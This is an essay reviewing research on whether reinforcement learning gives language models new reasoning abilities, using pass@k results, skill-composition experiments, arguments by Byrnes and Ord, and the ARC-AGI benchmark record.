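To find out whether a base model could already solve a problem, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

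pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Success rate per attempt | pass@8 | pass@256 | pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 2.5% | 9.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 23% | 64% |
| 2% | 15% | 99.4% | practically 100% |
| 50% | 99.6% | practically 100% | practically 100% |

A model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts will almost always solve it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises the rate to 80% makes the model much more useful, but it may only increase how often the model produces a solution it could already find.

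Training can even raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. For example, a base model might solve each of two test problems 2% of the time, and after training solve one 90% of the time and the other never. Its average pass@1 would rise from 2% to 45%, while its average pass@256 would fall from 99.4% to 50%.

### Whether the base model could already do it

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, ranging from 7 to 32 billion weights, to versions trained with reinforcement learning. On mathematics problems, the trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On a benchmark called Minerva, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 percentage points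 with 128 attempts. Results for code and problems with images were similar.

Lucky guesses could have produced some of these results. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would have a 23% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school mathematics problems and for five of the six AIME problems they could judge. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a solution has to pass a series of tests.

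They concluded that reinforcement learning of this kind draws on reasoning already present in the base model and sometimes narrows it. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a model with 1.5 billion weights. The paper examined 29 school problems that the model got right after reinforcement learning, but that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most probable next token. The base model solved all 29 within 64 randomly sampled attempts.

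An essentialist would expect this. But Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions. A distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat its base model at every number of attempts they tried. So the network could hold better methods than reinforcement learning had produced, and the limit came from the training. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer reinforcement learning would overtake the base model.

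Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a fall in pass@256 can hide new abilities. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its estimated success rate on that problem is 12.5%, and its pass@256 is already practically 100%. More training on the problem cannot raise that score, but it can narrow the model to a few approaches, so that it stops solving some other problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems. On two harder benchmarks, the last 15 passes raised average pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

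Chen and colleagues also tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems unsolved in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

But a model can fail a problem 256 times and still have had some chance of solving it. A model that solves a problem 0.3% of the time has a 46% chance of failing all 256 attempts. If training raises its rate to 3%, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in the next 256, and the problem will appear to have become solvable. Chen and colleagues' training method, which concentrates on unsolved problems, also expanded coverage only slightly on most benchmarks. Pass@256 ended within half a point of the base model's on three of the four, and on the fourth, AIME 2025,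 it rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30.

When all eight attempts at a problem fail, their method has no correct text to reinforce, so training only makes the failed attempts less likely. The model then has to write something else, which is sometimes right. It seems more natural to say that the base model contained the solution but rarely reached it than to say that failures taught it a new method. We can't rule out the second description, though, because each update changes weights that many problems share.

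Larger models don't settle the question either. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a base model with a trillion weights. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. They interpret this as discovery followed by sharpening, but they describe the discoveries as dormant patterns in the base model and call its pretrained knowledge a "rigid upper bound". The plateau is consistent with such a bound, but it could also occur if the run had stopped exploring new approaches.

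Another of their results shows that studying a single training run can be misleading. After similar reinforcement learning, a smaller model with 104 billion weights reached 71.2% on AIME 2024. When they instead trained its base model on solutions from the trillion-weight model, it reached 86.2%. The smaller network could evidently represent a much better method than it had found by trial and error. It also needed a specially designed reward before it began to check its own work, while the larger model began without one. Someone who saw only the smaller model might have concluded that self-checking is a mechanism engineers have to build in.

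Other researchers claim that longer training does produce something new. Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA reported in 2025 that prolonged reinforcement learning let a model solve problems that its base model never solved, however many attempts it made. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that this should be called a genuinely new way of solving a problem, since every step was already available to the base model. If a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row and the base model gets each step right 10% of the time, it will solve the problem once in 10²⁰ attempts, which in practice means never. If training raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model will succeed 36% of the time.

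His example makes pass@k less useful to both sides. A high pass@k shows that the base model could already produce a solution, but a pass@k of zero may mean either that the model lacks a mechanism or that it has all the parts but can't use them reliably enough to solve a long problem.

### A case where researchers controlled the strategies

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, avoided some of this ambiguity by deciding which strategies a model would know. They used a model with 1.5 billion weights and problems in arithmetic modulo 11, with unfamiliar symbols in place of the numbers. The model had to find the result from a starting number and a list of operations or, in other problems, find the starting number from the result.

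For example, somebody adds 3 to an unknown number, multiplies by 4 and gets 5, all modulo 11. To work backwards, one first multiplies by 3, which undoes the multiplication by 4 because 4 × 3 = 12 leaves a remainder of 1. This gives 5 × 3 = 15, or 4, and subtracting 3 gives 1. To work forwards, one writes the whole calculation as 4x + 1 = 5 and then solves for x. Both strategies work on both types of problem, but each is much easier on one type.

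Krishnamurthy and colleagues taught some copies of the model only the forward strategy, some only the backward one, and some a random mixture. All three groups got about 80% of short problems right. The researchers then trained them on longer problems with reinforcement learning. The forward-only models levelled off at around 60% and the backward-only ones at around 50%, while the models that knew both strategies rose to at least 95%. They had learned which strategy to use on which problem and carried out their strategies more reliably, but no model in the experiment invented a new one.

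The forward-only models fit the essentialist prediction very well. Training improved the strategies they already had but left a stable class of failures, and they lacked a strategy that another copy of the same network could easily learn. The experiment shows that two models with the same architecture and the same initial score can gain very different amounts from the same training. It used one small model and fairly short runs of up to 1,000 steps, so it doesn't rule out that reinforcement learning can sometimes produce a new strategy.

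*Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes related evidence from Gandhi and colleagues. Models that seldom checked their work, backtracked or set subgoals improved less under reinforcement learning. They improved considerably more if researchers first trained them on text rich in these behaviors.

### New combinations of old skills

Even if training can only select and improve strategies, it might still teach a model to combine them. *Primitives and Paths* also summarises an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, who trained models on individual functions but withheld the combinations. A model might know how to compute f and g without having seen f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning could then help the model acquire the unseen combination and apply what it had learned in new settings. So the training does more than change how often the model uses complete solutions it already had.

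The separate skills do seem to be necessary. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) tested whether models could combine facts stored in their weights with facts from a text they were given. Training a model on each skill separately was not enough to make it combine them well. Reinforcement learning led to general success on the combined task only in models that already had both skills.

Even with the right skills, a model may never find a combination of them that earns a reward. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) used 21 functions that transform strings, such as by rotating them or making them lowercase. These functions can form 194,481 chains of four. Reinforcement learning alone left accuracy on these chains below 3%. Training the model first on examples of composition brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. Reinforcement learning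 alone had used up to twice as much training text. This resembles the parity problem, where gradient descent gets almost no signal until most of the solution is in place.

Training a model on combined problems can help it solve longer combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the answer to the first became part of the second. After reinforcement learning on these pairs, a model with 4 billion weights solved 69% of chains of three problems, compared with 40% for one trained on the original problems. A 30-billion-weight model improved from 58% to 78%.

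Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, looked more closely at which combinations transfer. They trained models on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers into an expression that equals a target. After reinforcement learning, the models could handle more numbers than they had practised with and could build expressions of new shapes. But they learned balanced expressions, such as (a + b) × (c − d), before lopsided ones, and remained weak at expressions with most of the operations on the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)), possibly because the model has to write "a −" before it has worked out what the bracket should contain.

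An essentialist can point out that the models in these experiments started with the component skills. This is true, but simple components can be enough if they combine freely, as NAND gates do. The results so far suggest that trained models can combine their skills well beyond their training examples, but only in some ways.

Two studies found a class of problems on which training barely improved performance. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models wrote programs that simulate moving objects. Reinforcement learning raised their success rate on problems with unseen combinations, such as a moving box with gravity, from almost zero to 60–70%. The rate stayed near zero on problems that required a qualitatively new kind of motion, such as a perfectly repeating path.

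*OMEGA* (2025) found a similar gap in mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on one type of problem, rotating polygons, from 13% to about 80%. It brought only limited gains on problems that combined separately practised skills, and accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required a new strategy. Training lowered accuracy in one such setting, where the base model had done unusually well.

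Among the reinforcement-learning experiments, these near-zero results best support the prediction of stable failures. However, they come from particular training runs in 2025. It is also hard to say what makes a strategy new, because any strategy consists of smaller steps. A model that fails to find one may lack a step, or it may know all the steps but never have tried them in the right order. Researchers could tell these cases apart by showing the model a few solutions. If it could then solve a wide range of similar problems, it probably had the steps already.

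### How much imitation and longer reasoning contribute

Byrnes argued in 2026 that language models still get most of their abilities from imitation, by which he means training on text, rather than from reinforcement learning. His claim is about where the models' knowledge came from, and he doesn't deny that reinforcement learning matters in practice.

One of Byrnes's arguments is that reinforcement learning gives a model far less information than text prediction does. In text prediction, the model learns something from every token about what it should have predicted. In reinforcement learning, it may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right. Byrnes estimates that even if developers used half their computing power for reinforcement learning, it might supply only 0.01% of the information.

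He also compares how much each stage of training improves a model's chance of success. If random text would solve a task once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts and the base model solves it once in 1,000, imitation has multiplied the chance of success by about 2³²². Reinforcement learning that then raises the success rate to 90% multiplies it by about 2¹⁰. He also takes the fact that models' written reasoning is still mostly readable as a sign that reinforcement learning has not transformed them. Reinforcement learning rewards the final answer and generally gives the model no reason to keep its reasoning in ordinary language, so he would expect a transformed model's reasoning to be far stranger.

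These arguments make it likely that imitation supplies most of the material, but they are weaker evidence about which stage supplies the mechanism that an essentialist cares about. Much of the factor of 2³²² comes from learning to write relevant sentences at all. A commenter also objected that general reasoning methods may take very little information to specify, since a whole learning algorithm can fit into 500 lines of code, while facts that hardly matter, such as which pastry a bakery sells, take a great deal.

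Byrnes accepts that reinforcement learning can build large bodies of knowledge without imitation. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in about three days of training. He thinks nothing comparable is happening in language models. He believes people can figure things out over long periods in a way that language models never will, which makes him an essentialist about these models, though not about learning machines in general. He stated this as an opinion without defending it, and said he finds it tricky to turn into concrete predictions about what future models will be unable to do.

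In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning helps language models mostly by enabling them to make good use of longer chains of thought. In one comparison, a reasoning model wrote about 30 times as much as its base model. Training improved its performance somewhat at equal length, but the extra length improved it much more.

Ord based his estimates on charts that OpenAI published for its early reasoning models. On AIME problems, letting the o1 model write 100 times as much raised its score from roughly 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much computing power for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. On that trend, training would have to increase 10,000-fold to match the effect of a 100-fold increase in writing. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes, so Ord worked from the slopes, but a later chart for o3 showed a rise from 26% to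 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training.

He calculated from this and other estimates that a gain comparable to the step from one numbered GPT model to the next would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning. Developers could afford the early increases because they started from so little of it.

His estimates concern the resources required, so they don't show that any ability is out of reach. They do make "more training will produce it" a much weaker prediction unless its defender says how much more. They also complicate comparisons of a model's abilities before and after training. A transformer can solve more kinds of problems when it writes more steps, even with the same weights. If training mainly teaches a model to continue working productively for more steps, an essentialist may call that a refinement of an existing habit, while a defender of completeness will answer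 that the habit gives the model access to its general computing power.

### Chollet's prediction and the ARC-AGI record

The AI researcher François Chollet made one of the better-known essentialist predictions. In 2019 he designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that test how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

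Chollet held that language models apply patterns they stored during training, and so would not solve genuinely new problems on their own, however large they became. In the essentialist argument's terms, his M is the ability to put together a new program for a new problem. He recommended combining neural networks with a search through possible programs.

Scores on the later versions of the test have risen quickly. On ARC-AGI-2, the best score rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with interactive environments, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the tests, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on this version with the standard software that ARC Prize uses to compare models, and 99.9% with software that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI.

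Anyone who predicted that ARC-AGI-2 problems would stay out of reach was wrong. Chollet's claim is harder to assess because of the word "alone". In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the original ARC test, and 87.5% with far more computing power. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough and did not dismiss it as memorisation. He guessed that o3 searches through possible chains of thought while it works on a puzzle, and so assembles a program in ordinary language. If he is right, o3 succeeded because it had gained the mechanism that earlier language models lacked.

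Chollet had recommended a search of this general kind before o3 appeared, so this was not simply an excuse after the fact. But he acknowledged that people outside OpenAI could only speculate about how o3 worked. An OpenAI researcher had described its predecessor, o1, as "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and said that o3 took the same approach further. If so, the search consists of the same kind of network writing and reading its own text, and whether this counts as a language model "alone" depends partly on definition. In that case, the original prediction gives little reason to expect such models to fail the next test.

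We can't tell from the scores which of these readings is right, because systems with very different mechanisms could get the same score. One system might infer a puzzle's rule directly. Another might have practised on thousands of artificial puzzles and recognise most rules as variations on familiar ones. A third might propose rules almost at random and test each one on the example grids. If one proposal in 500 is right, 2,000 proposals will include a correct one 98% of the time, and testing will eliminate most of the wrong ones. The system could therefore score very well even though most of its guesses are wrong. It might do much worse on mathematics problems, because most of them don't come with such examples.

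GPT-6 Astra's two scores differed by 37 percentage points, and because the model was the same, the difference came from the software around it. An essentialist could say that the software supplied a missing mechanism for managing memory. A defender of completeness could reply that the model already had the ability to solve the environments and lacked only a good place to keep notes, like a person doing long multiplication without paper. To decide between them, researchers would have to vary the software one feature at a time. If plain text storage closed most of the gap, the rest of the ability must have come from the model. If the gap closed only when the software selected what to store, part of the ability would belong to the software.
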